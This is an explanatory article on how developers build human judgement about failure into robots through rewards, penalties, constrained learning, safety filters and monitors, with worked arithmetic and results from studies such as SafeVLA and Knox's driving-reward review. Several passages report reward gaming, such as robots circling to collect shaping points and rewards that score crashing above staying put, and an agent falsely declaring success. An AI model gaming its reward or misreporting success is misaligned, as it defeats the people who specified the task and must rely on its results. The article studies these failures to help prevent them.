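# How developers build human concern about failure into robots: rewards, supporting models, rules and monitors

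## What does it mean that a robot does not share our idea of failure?

A robot fails when it does something that the people it works for or near did not want. Failure has to be defined by what people want because the robot has no standard of its own. Its program turns sensor readings into motor commands, and it treats a broken cup like any other arrangement of objects unless a developer has made it count as something worse. Developers of robots for kitchens, warehouses or roads therefore have to add human judgement themselves and choose where in the system to put it.

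A robot carrying a full mug of coffee across a kitchen to a person at the table can fail in ways that anyone watching could list. It can spill the coffee on the floor or on somebody's hand, break the mug, or bump the person with its arm. It can also move flawlessly and give the coffee to the wrong person, which no measurement of its movements would reveal.

People do not all count the same things as failures or weigh them the same way, so a developer who builds a human view of failure into a robot is always building in the view of particular people. Muravyov and Cila (2026), in *Designing with Fallibility*, call robot fallibility a contested and socially embedded category, and ask who gets to define it. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot failing at a pick-and-place task in five different ways. After each video, they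 bet part of their pay on either the robot's success or a fair coin. Mistakes, which in the usual taxonomy of human error are faults in the plan rather than the execution, reduced the robot's perceived reliability the least, and viewers came to see it as reliable again once it succeeded.

### Where a robot's behaviour comes from

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. In current robots, the policy is often a trained neural network. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction such as "bring Anna the coffee" and output movements. Developers train policies in two main ways. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) distinguishes them by whether developers supply a reward function or examples from an expert.

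In reinforcement learning the developer writes a reward function, a formula that scores each step of behaviour with a number. The robot tries things out, often in simulation, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total score goes up. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, write the quantity to maximise as the expected value of

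r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less. Suppose the mug robot earns 1 point when the mug reaches the person and nothing otherwise, with γ at 0.99. A delivery at step 100 is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A gentler delivery at step 150 is worth about 0.22. If the fast delivery slops a third of the coffee onto the floor it still scores 0.37, because the sum has no term for coffee.

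Imitation learning does not use a reward. A human expert demonstrates the task, usually many times. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. The expert's idea of failure then affects the policy only through what the expert avoided doing. In the position paper *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out that most data collection concentrates on successful runs. A policy trained only on successful deliveries has no example of what to do when a mug is already tipping.

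### The vase

The standard example of a term missing from a reward comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only the box counts, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The paper says that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" about everything else. Indifference here means that two routes get the same score if they differ only in what happens to the vase, so the robot will take the destructive route if it saves even a little time.

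It is tempting to put the broken vase down to stupidity. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, closed off that reading with a toy room in which the robot has a complete model of how the world works. Alice asks it to go to a purple door, the reward pays only for being at the door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. The robot's model predicts the breakage correctly. The robot takes the path anyway, since nothing in the reward makes an intact vase worth a detour. A better camera or better physics would change nothing. (Whether a machine could care about a vase in some richer sense is a question for philosophers, and the arithmetic is the same either way.)

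A developer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues add that a room contains many other things a robot could damage, such as walls and electrical sockets it might short out. The textbook section *Social Impact* makes the same point about a coffee-delivery robot, which should not spill on the carpet or run over cats. There are too many ways to go wrong to specify them all for each task. Bharadhwaj gives an example that a list of forbidden outcomes would hardly capture. Before setting a cup of water on a table with electronics on it, a careful person might push the electronics aside. A reward for placing the cup gives a robot no reason to do this.

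Shah and Krasheninnikov's remedy was to infer some of the missing terms from the state of the room. If Alice has lived there for a while and the vase is still whole, she has presumably been walking around it. Their algorithm recovered such preferences in small grid worlds, though it learned little about a vase far from Alice's usual paths.

### Three gaps between an event and a response

When the mug robot spills and carries on, the fault may be in what it senses, how it classifies what it senses, or what it does next, and each fault needs a different repair.

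A **sensing gap** means that the event never reaches the robot's inputs. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot with no sense of smell that serves spoiled milk. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tests in simulation how well vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, can act through a body. The test has a sensing gap by design, because collisions displace objects but no touch signal reaches the model.

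The mug robot has a real counterpart in *Hold My Beer*, in which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots to walk while carrying nearly full cups. Their policy takes in joint positions and speeds, the body's rotation and tilt, its own recent actions and the commands it has to follow, but no information about the liquid. The reward penalises sudden acceleration and tilting of the hand, a measurable proxy for the spilling that people care about. The proxy works rather well. While the robot stepped in place, its average hand acceleration was around 5 m/s² under the default controller, and the new policy can keep it below 2. But the policy's inputs would not register an overfilled cup.

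In a **judging gap**, the event reaches the robot's inputs, but nothing classes it as a failure. The vase is one example. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes another, in VLMs that plan manufacturing tasks. The gripper drops a part while moving it, and the next image shows the gripper empty. With no record of the previous moment, the model cannot tell whether the part was dropped or placed, so it treats the part as successfully placed and moves on to the next subtask. It is harder to say how common such misjudgements are. In one simulated evaluation in *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot agent failed in 231 of 352 attempts. In 79% of those failures, it stopped with simulation time left because it had run out of planning turns, given up or wrongly declared success. That figure combines all three endings, so the share that were false declarations of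 success is unknown.

In an **acting gap**, the system registers the hazard, and even describes it correctly, but barely changes its behaviour. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. The study compared simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier reading the model's internal visual representation could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly, but the planned paths still ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples. In another test, where a car ahead stopped, the model slowed by only about 2 m/s and hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes where only braking would avoid it.

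The planned path mostly followed the car's own recent speed. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle broadside, the share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by 0.41 metres. They then gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position as a braking constraint, without retraining the model. Collisions with the stopped car fell from 13 to none, and the share of colliding paths in the obstacle scenes fell to 14.5%. The model could brake and information about the hazard was available, but that information had too little influence on braking, a problem that a better camera would not fix. The study used only simulated hazards, and a classifier's success at finding the obstacle does not prove that the model itself uses that information.

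### Four places to put the human judgement

A developer can change the training signal, add a second learned model, put fixed code around the policy, or add an external monitor. Each method addresses some gaps but not others.

| Where it acts | Form it takes | Gap it can close | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Penalties in the reward, or a better choice of demonstrations | Judging and acting, by changing the policy itself | Someone foresaw the failure and can measure it in training |
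| Supporting model | A trained model that scores success or predicts danger | Judging | A link from its verdict to the robot's behaviour |
| Fixed code around the policy | A filter on commands, or a fallback routine | Acting | A condition that sensors can check |
| Outside watcher | A monitor that raises an alarm | Judging, and sensing if it has sensors of its own | Someone or something that responds in time |

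Penalties are the most direct way to build in this concern. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, mention one that would suit the kitchen, which deducts reward for carrying a glass of water over sensitive equipment. They add that it is hard to anticipate where along a robot's path the crucial action will come. A reward can also specify the right outcome but leave a loophole that lets the robot score without achieving it.

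A supporting model supplies a judgement that the policy lacks. It may be a reward model, which scores how well the robot has done the task, or a danger model, which estimates how likely a state or action is to lead to serious failure. Such a model could classify the brown puddle on the kitchen floor as a spill. Its output affects the robot's behaviour only if it is used in training or by whatever chooses the next action, and the driving study shows how weak that link can be.

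Fixed code can constrain a robot's actions however its policy responds. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) defines a safety filter as a mechanism that intercepts the policy's candidate actions and changes or overrides them to satisfy a constraint. Runtime assurance is a similar method that pairs a capable but uncertified controller with a verified one, and switches to the verified one when safety is at risk. The programmer decides in advance what to prevent, and the code can test only for conditions the programmer could express as sensor readings. It is easy to write a rule that slows the robot within half a metre of a person, but not one that stops it from serving the wrong person.

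Runtime monitors watch the robot as it works and raise an alarm when failure seems near or under way. Control may then pass to a human, though Sinha and colleagues warn that too many handovers can overwhelm the operators. Existing monitors for VLAs predict whether the instructed task will fail, according to *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026), and were not designed to flag a robot that competently does something forbidden. In that paper's simulated scene, adding a negation to the instruction had no detectable effect on which task OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, carried out. If a robot like that is told not to give the coffee to Ben, it may hand it to him without spilling it, and a monitor that predicts task failure would not raise an alarm.

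The sensing gap is the hardest to close because it limits what all the software can do. If no sensor on or off the robot can detect that the milk is sour, no penalty or filter can respond to it at the table.

### Brittleness and distribution shift

Engineers call a system brittle when it works in the cases its designers foresaw and fails without warning outside them. An emergency stop can be brittle in this way. If someone steps in front of the mug robot, the stop routine brakes at full force and the arm misses the person, but hot coffee spills out of the mug. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, note that earlier work on stopping robot arms considered empty ones, for which braking as hard as possible is fine. Their routine brakes as fast as it can without spilling, but it requires that the arm was already moving without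 sloshing the liquid when the stop began.

Brittleness in learned systems usually comes from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers built or tested a system and those in which it is used. For a kitchen robot, this could be a new lamp or a table that has moved. Amodei and colleagues worried particularly about silent bad decisions, where the system gives no sign that the conditions are unfamiliar.

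The effect can be large in current VLAs and related models. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, the policy tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded 96.75% of the time. Its success rate fell to 80.03% over 10,030 altered versions of those tasks, and to 65.67% when the camera viewpoint changed. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% in the original settings and 87.8% across the same kinds of alteration, but only 60.9% when the camera moved and 58.4% when the objects moved. The policy in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) still succeeded 94.5% of the time when the camera changed, but its performance dropped substantially on another test when object positions or task goals changed. All three policies score above 96% on the standard tasks, but those scores can't be used to predict which changes will make each policy perform worse.

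Distribution shift and the vase are separate problems. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a perfectly robust robot with the wrong reward would still break things in every kitchen. The remedies can also be as brittle as the policy. Cercola and colleagues built an automatic version of their braking fix, with a hazard detector trained on scenes from one driving simulator. It worked at new sites in that simulator, but on images from a second simulator, the detector could no longer tell scenes with the hazard from scenes without it.

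## How much should a failure cost the robot?

A developer who wants a robot to stop breaking mugs can subtract points every time it breaks one. The score for a trip then has a penalty term:

score = points for arriving − cost of the time taken − P × (mugs broken)

P is the penalty weight, the number of reward points the robot loses for each breakage. Choosing P is harder than adding the penalty term, because the same robot can be reckless if P is too low and motionless if P is too high.

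### Pricing a broken mug

Suppose the mug robot earns 10 points for reaching the table, whether or not the mug is still whole. A fast route costs 1 point in time and breaks the mug on 5% of trips. A slow route costs 3 points and breaks it on 0.1%. The robot can also stay where it is and score 0. Leaving discounting aside, the average scores are

- fast route: 10 − 1 − 0.05P = 9 − 0.05P
- slow route: 10 − 3 − 0.001P = 7 − 0.001P
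- staying put: 0

Without a penalty, the fast route scores 2 points more than the slow one. Each point of P lowers the fast route's score by 0.049 more than the slow route's, so the slow route scores higher only if P is more than 2/0.049, or about 41 points. At 7,000 points the slow route's score reaches zero, and above that the robot does best by not moving. The robot therefore takes the slow route whether the developer sets P at 50 or 5,000.

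The range depends on how reliable the slow route is. If the slow route breaks the mug on 2% of trips, it scores 7 − 0.02P. That is higher than the fast route's score only when the penalty P is above about 67 points. Above 350 points, staying put scores higher than the slow route.

| Penalty for a breakage | Fast route | Slow route, 0.1% breakage | Slow route, 2% breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 6.99 | 6.8 |
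| 100 | 4 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | −41 | 6 | −13 |
| 10,000 | −491 | −3 | −193 |

With a penalty of 1,000, the better robot delivers carefully and the worse one doesn't deliver at all. If the slow route's breakage rate rises above about 3.9%, no penalty will make a robot choose that route, because any penalty high enough to rule out the fast route also makes staying put better than either.

The developer seldom knows these breakage rates when writing the reward, and they change as the robot learns. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that many rewards for self-driving cars subtract a hand-picked number for any collision. The review objects that such a number is hard to interpret, since its effect depends on the size of the other terms in the reward. The penalty is also the same for a slow scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at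 speed. Some of the rewards reviewed penalize hitting a person more than hitting a post, or multiply the penalty by the square of the car's speed plus a constant.

Developers also choose whether staying put scores zero. Many driving rewards subtract a little for every moment that passes, to discourage dawdling. Abouelazm and colleagues describe how, when an obstacle blocks the road, the penalties for a long wait can add up to more than the collision penalty, so that driving into the obstacle scores better. The mug robot would have the same problem if it lost half a point for each second of waiting and 20 points for bumping into somebody. If it waited more than 40 seconds behind a person chatting in the doorway, it would lose more points than if it had pushed through at the start.

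### Two tests of published rewards

Researchers have published rewards with this kind of fault. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to their authors for the missing particulars. In nine of the ten, they could calculate what the reward would pay for a given drive. (In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible.)

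They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, scores a crash above staying parked. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for each unit of collision damage. Over a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues put the successful drive at 1,003 points, the crash at 501 and the parked car at 0. The crash scores so well because half a kilometre of progress earns more points than the collision removes. In another of the seven rewards, a collision and running out of time each subtract 50 points, but a stationary car also loses points at every step for being below the desired speed. The stationary car ends up at about −3,700,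 against +175 for the crash.

Their other test asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Take the three outcomes of crashing, staying parked and arriving safely, and write G for the score of each. At some probability p of arriving safely, setting out and staying parked have the same average score:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash))

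The indifference point, p, is the chance of arriving safely below which a car would score better by staying at home. This test is useful only for the two rewards that got the first ranking right. One of them, by Isele and colleagues in 2018, was for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 point for getting across and takes off 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each step. Knox and colleagues scored a successful crossing at 0.8, a crash halfway at −10.1 and a car that sits still until time runs out at −1. The indifference point is therefore 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which means that a car that crashed on one crossing in six would score about as well as one that never moved.

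To compare this with human drivers, they converted the result into distance per collision:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The fraction counts the successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 adds the half-trip that ended in one. For the 20-metre crossing, this gives a collision every 110 metres. The stricter of the two rewards gives one about every kilometre. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk teenage drivers. They took the rate for Americans aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, the estimated effect of being over the drink-drive limit. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that would have been acceptable.

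These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume a route length for several papers, but the difference between one kilometre and three wouldn't explain a 2,000-fold gap. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads. The tests also don't measure how the trained cars drove, and a policy may crash less often than its reward would make acceptable. The rewards came from research papers published from 2017 to 2020, and all eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error.

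The mug example shows why a reward needs to pass both tests. With a penalty of 10 points, breaking the mug on the slow route scores 7 − 10 = −3, which is below the zero for staying put, so the ranking is right. But the robot would still score higher on average by setting out than by staying put if it broke the mug on fewer than 70% of trips, because the two scores are equal at a breakage rate of 7/10.

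Developers can run the same calculation backwards to choose the penalty. If the household will accept one breakage in a hundred trips but would rather fetch its own coffee than accept a higher risk, P should be 7/0.01, or 700. With that penalty, a robot whose slow route has a 2% chance of a breakage stays put, as the household wants, though this may frustrate its developer.

### The robot that learns not to move

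Knox and colleagues consider an objection to their own tests: a robot needs a lenient penalty in order to learn, even if the comparison with drunk teenagers makes that penalty seem too low. Suppose a robot at the start of training is so clumsy that it breaks the mug on half of its trips by either route. With a penalty of 700, it loses an average of 343 points per trip on the slow route, and the training algorithm will correctly favor standing still. The robot then stops making trips and never gets the practice it needs to become careful. With a penalty of 10, it would average 2 points per trip on the slow route and 4 on the fast one, so it would keep going.

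They reply that the reward defines the task, so it should not depend on how skilled the robot is. A penalty low enough to keep a bad driver practising is too low once the driver improves. They suggest starting from a policy that is already fairly good, such as one trained on demonstrations. Alternatively, the developer can set the true penalty at a level people would accept, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it as the robot improves, so that the final stage of training uses the true penalty. This is a temporary form of reward shaping.

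Knox and colleagues also propose setting the penalty by expressing every outcome in money, so that a developer can add the terms without inventing weights. They were surprised by how many outcomes already have a price. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a delivered coffee is worth a dollar to the household, 10 points equal a dollar, and the robot should lose 80 points for breaking an $8 mug. That is far below the 700 points that came from tolerating one breakage in a hundred. A household that insists on 700 is in effect valuing the mug at $70, so it is probably also worried about scalds from hot coffee, which should have their own term.

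### A limit instead of a price

People often find it easier to say how much failure they will accept than what a failure is worth. A constrained Markov decision process lets the developer state the problem that way. It keeps the reward for the task and counts failures separately, as a cost. Training then looks for the policy π that will

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where J_R is the average total reward, J_C is the average total cost and b is the limit. For the mug robot, the cost is 1 if the mug breaks and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 1% means b = 0.01.

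The usual way to solve this turns the limit back into a price, but lets the training algorithm find it. The Lagrangian combines the two totals:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − b)

The multiplier λ does the work of the penalty weight P. Training alternates between adjusting the policy to raise L and adjusting the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (J_C − b))

where α sets the size of the adjustment. When the robot breaks too many mugs the price goes up, and when it breaks fewer than the limit allows the price comes down.

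With the original routes, a 1% limit, α = 100 and λ starting at 0, the robot begins on the fast route. It breaks 5% of its mugs, which is 4 percentage points over the limit, so λ rises by 4 each round. After eleven rounds λ is 44, above the 41 at which the slow route becomes better, and the robot switches. It now breaks only 0.1% of its mugs, so λ falls by 0.9 each round. After four more rounds λ is 40.4, the fast route is better again, and the robot switches back. The next round raises λ to 44.4.

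So the algorithm finds the threshold of about 41 without anyone calculating it, but then keeps moving above and below it. Tayal and Nambi (2026) list this oscillation among the method's known weaknesses in *ShieldVLA*, and also object that the limit applies only to the average. In the mug example, the best policy under the limit takes the fast route on about 18% of trips, because that saves time and brings average breakage to exactly 1%. Someone who set that limit may not have expected the robot to break as many mugs as it allows in order to save time.

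A limit can also leave the robot motionless. If the slow route breaks 2% of mugs, neither route meets the 1% limit. The best policy is then to deliver by the slow route half the time and stay put the other half. The multiplier is 350, the penalty at which the slow route and staying put score the same.

### SafeVLA: a limit tested on a robot policy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a vision-language-action model in *SafeVLA*. They started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations in simulated houses, then trained it further by reinforcement learning on three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one from elsewhere in the house. The simulator added to the cost whenever the robot got stuck or collided in a tight corner, hit something it had seen earlier but could no longer see, disturbed fragile items near its target, knocked down a precariously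 balanced object, or touched dangerous equipment such as a stove.

For comparison, they trained two other policies from the same starting policy, one with a reward for the task alone and one with the safety costs subtracted from that reward as a fixed penalty. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per attempt in houses not used in training.

| Further training | Find an object | Pick up | Fetch |
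|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2%, cost 12.36 | 91.2%, cost 7.08 | 60.5%, cost 43.36 |
| Fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.76 | 91.8%, cost 7.50 | 45.0%, cost 18.19 |
| Limit with a changing multiplier | 86.5%, cost 1.85 | 92.8%, cost 0.37 | 63.7%, cost 8.08 |

Across the three tasks, the limit cut the cost by about 84% compared with training on the task reward alone, and the robot succeeded slightly more often. The fixed penalty reduced cost on two tasks but also made the robot succeed less often on them, and it didn't help on the pick-up task.

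In principle, a fixed penalty equal to the multiplier's final value ranks behaviours in the same way, so a poor result from one fixed penalty could just mean that it was badly chosen. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried several, and none that kept within the limit matched the success rate of the changing multiplier. The changing multiplier may have done better partly because it starts at 0.001 and climbs early in training. Knox and colleagues recommended a similar, gradually rising penalty for robots that would otherwise freeze.

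A low cost can also mean that a robot has given up. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses the same tasks, warns that the cost may be lower because the robot took a safer path or because the episode ended before it reached its goal. Giving up cannot explain the SafeVLA results in the table, because success also rose. But giving up was the right thing to do when Zhang and colleagues gave the robots goals they could almost never reach. The policy trained on the task reward alone had an average cost of 71.68, much of it from repeated collisions. The constrained policy explored for a while, often stopped, and averaged 2.20.

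Tayal and Nambi retested the SafeVLA method on the same family of tasks with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt as successful only if the robot reaches the goal without a single violation. The robot succeeded in 59% of navigation attempts and 34% of fetches, compared with 45% and 15% without any safety training. The limit helps a good deal, but about two-thirds of fetches still end in a failure or a violation. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation, though Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a pick-up policy on a physical two-armed robot.

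### What the developer still has to decide

If developers set a limit on failures, they don't have to guess how large the penalty for each failure should be. They still have to decide which events count as failures, how many are acceptable and what will detect them.

Bharadhwaj notes that most work on safe reinforcement learning uses simple checks for failure, such as whether the robot has fallen over. SafeVLA's five events are more ambitious, but each adds 1 point to a single total, so touching a stove counts the same as bumping a wall. The total fell compared with training on the task reward alone, but about 97% of the reduction came from corners and blind spots, by far the most frequent violations. Contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per attempt. Those numbers are small enough that the rise could be due to chance, but an unweighted total would not discourage trading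 more of these contacts for a larger drop in other violations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity matters and leave weighting events by severity for later work.

They also tested whether the robot had learned to avoid unlisted events. They asked GPT-4 to look through records of unsafe behaviour and propose new categories, such as hitting walls or getting stuck in doorways. The cost of these fell from 11.14 to 0.53. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the original five events covered at least 95% of the violations in every new category, so training had already penalised nearly all of them.

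The robot also has to encounter these events during training. When the policy was trained in simple one-room scenes without the deliberate hazards, its cost on the object-finding task was 5.01 instead of 1.85, even though the limit worked in the same way. This is a reason to train in simulation, where breakages do no physical damage. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety (2026)* notes that trials on physical robots are expensive and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences. Checking that a robot meets a limit also takes many trials. A mug robot would need about 300 trips in a row without a breakage before its owner could be 95% confident that the true breakage rate was below 1%.

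Zhang and colleagues limited the robot's cost to 20% of the level at which the policy trained on the task reward had settled. They chose a relative limit to avoid an arbitrary absolute one, and they showed that tighter limits lowered costs, though success fell slightly at 10%. But 20% of a high cost can still be too high. The constrained robot averaged a cost of about 8 per fetch, and they didn't ask any household whether that was acceptable. The indifference test instead starts with the risk that people would accept.

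In the simulator, the program has exact data on which objects touched. To find precariously balanced objects, SafeVLA's code gives every object in the scene a tiny push, records which ones move, and then puts everything back. Nobody can do that in a kitchen, so a real robot would have to judge from camera images whether something had gone wrong, and its training would count only the failures it detected.

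Changed conditions are also a problem, because the multiplier adjusts only during training. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours of walls and floors, the cost of a fetch rose from 8.98 to 15.34. (Their main results give the unaltered figure as 8.08.) Tayal and Nambi tested SafeVLA on a small wheeled robot in simulation, and the cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 when they changed the lighting.

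An unreliable detector effectively changes the limit or penalty that the developer chose. If the mug robot's camera misses half of the breakages, a 1% limit on breakages allows an actual rate of 2%. A 60-point penalty has the effect of a 30-point one, so the robot goes back to the fast route.

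## Can intermediate rewards guide a robot without changing its goal?

A penalty lowers the score for failure, but a robot in training also needs some successes to learn from. Suppose the mug robot earns 10 points when the mug reaches the person and nothing before that. At the start of training, its movements are close to random. If a delivery takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four directions to choose from each time, a random attempt succeeds about once in a trillion tries. Every other attempt scores zero, whether the robot got within a metre of the table or walked into the fridge, so training doesn't favour either one.

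Engineers call such a reward sparse. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, tested sparse rewards on a standard set of simulated robots. A robot hand learning to handle an object scored 38,777 with its usual hand-designed reward and 0 with a sparse one. A humanoid's score dropped only from 7,554 to 5,237, so sparse rewards lower performance much more on some tasks than on others.

Designers therefore add smaller rewards for things that usually lead to success, which is called reward shaping. This can go wrong even when each added reward is sensible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the dungeon game NetHack. A program can easily detect that a player has won, but learning agents win so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for winning. Researchers usually reward the game score instead, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting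 gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

### A hint that pays for walking in circles

An obvious hint for the mug robot is one point for each metre it gains towards the person. Suppose it loses nothing for moving away again. It starts five metres from the person, covers a metre per step, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Walking straight there earns five hints and the delivery:

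1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 14.5

The robot could instead walk in a small circle that brings it a metre closer on one step and takes it a metre further away on the next. It then earns a point on every second step for as long as it keeps going:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

Under this reward, the best policy is to carry the coffee round in circles and never deliver it.

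Knox uses almost the same example in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, with 1 point for any step towards a goal and 0 for any other. Giving 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for anything else stops the circling, but it also builds in the designer's belief about where the goal is. If somebody moves the goal, the robot loses points for heading to the right place. Knox's sound version subtracts 1 for every step until arrival, so the total depends only on the time taken. But then every attempt that runs out of time scores the same, and the robot again has little to learn from.

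*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) traces this problem to 1998 work by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which attempts at shaping changed the best policy unpredictably and for the worse. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that has to ride a bicycle to a distant goal and gets a bonus for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the learner may earn the most reward by riding in circles.

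### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of hint that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bonus is positive when the robot's situation improves and negative when it worsens. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential-Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, warn that naively written hints can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants. They contrast the bonus with direct shaping, which adds the value of Φ itself to the reward at every moment. Direct shaping could reward the mug robot for standing near the person, and the robot would keep collecting that reward as long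 as it didn't hand over the mug.

To see why the bonus is harmless, follow the robot through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and discount each bonus as usual:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)
- last step: γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first line cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels its opposite in the third, and so on down the list. Only the two outermost terms survive:

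total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum, so the total doesn't depend on the robot's route. If the robot runs forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and every policy's intermediate rewards add up to exactly −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Adding the same number to every policy's score can't change which policy is best.

For the circling robot, let Φ be minus the distance to the person in metres, so that it starts at −5. Moving from five metres to four now earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04 points, and moving back loses 0.95. Each lap still brings a small gain, but the discounted gains from circling forever add up to only 5. The robot that walks straight to the person also collects a total bonus of 5, plus the points for the delivery, so it scores 14.6 compared with the circling robot's 5.

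In most training runs, each attempt ends, for instance when the robot delivers the mug, breaks it or runs out of time. T is then finite, and the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. To keep the guarantee, the designer should set Φ to zero in every state where an attempt can end.

Ignoring that condition can make a worse outcome score higher than a better one. In an example without discounting, breaking the mug ends the attempt with −3 points, while standing still until time runs out scores 0. If the designer leaves Φ as minus the distance, a robot that starts five metres from the person and drops the mug one metre away collects a bonus of −1 + 5 = 4, for a total of 1. A robot that stands still gets no bonus, so its total is 0. With this bonus, breaking the mug scores better than not making the trip, the same mistake as in most of the driving rewards. If Φ is zero for both endings, each robot gets a bonus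 of 5, and the correct order returns, with a total of 2 for breaking the mug and 5 for standing still.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### What the theorem protects

The theorem also means that a potential-based bonus cannot add anything the original goal left out. If the original reward has no term for coffee on the floor, a designer might try to add one by lowering Φ by 20 whenever there is a spill. The robot would lose 20 points when it spilled the coffee, but Φ has to be zero when the attempt ends, so the robot would get the 20 points back on the last step. To make spills count, the designer has to change the goal itself by adding a penalty or a limit.

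The guarantee also applies to the best policy, which training may never find. Knox notes that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state, as in a table. Robots with cameras use neural networks instead. Even in simpler settings, a safe hint may not help much. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that how much it helps depends on the ordinary rewards and on the learner's initial estimates of the value of its actions. Raising or lowering the potential by the same amount in every state can make the hint more effective without changing which states it favours.

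### How designers actually write hints

Few of the driving researchers used the safe form. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed shaped the reward, and that another two arguably did. The hints favoured staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving oddly. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none of the eight separated the hints from the goal or discussed whether the hints were safe. One did report that its cars missed the best line round the track partly because the reward held them to the centre.

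The teams that tuned their rewards by trial and error trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and trained it again. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that the tuning had removed such loopholes. But a reward tuned this way may suit only the training set-up the designer used.

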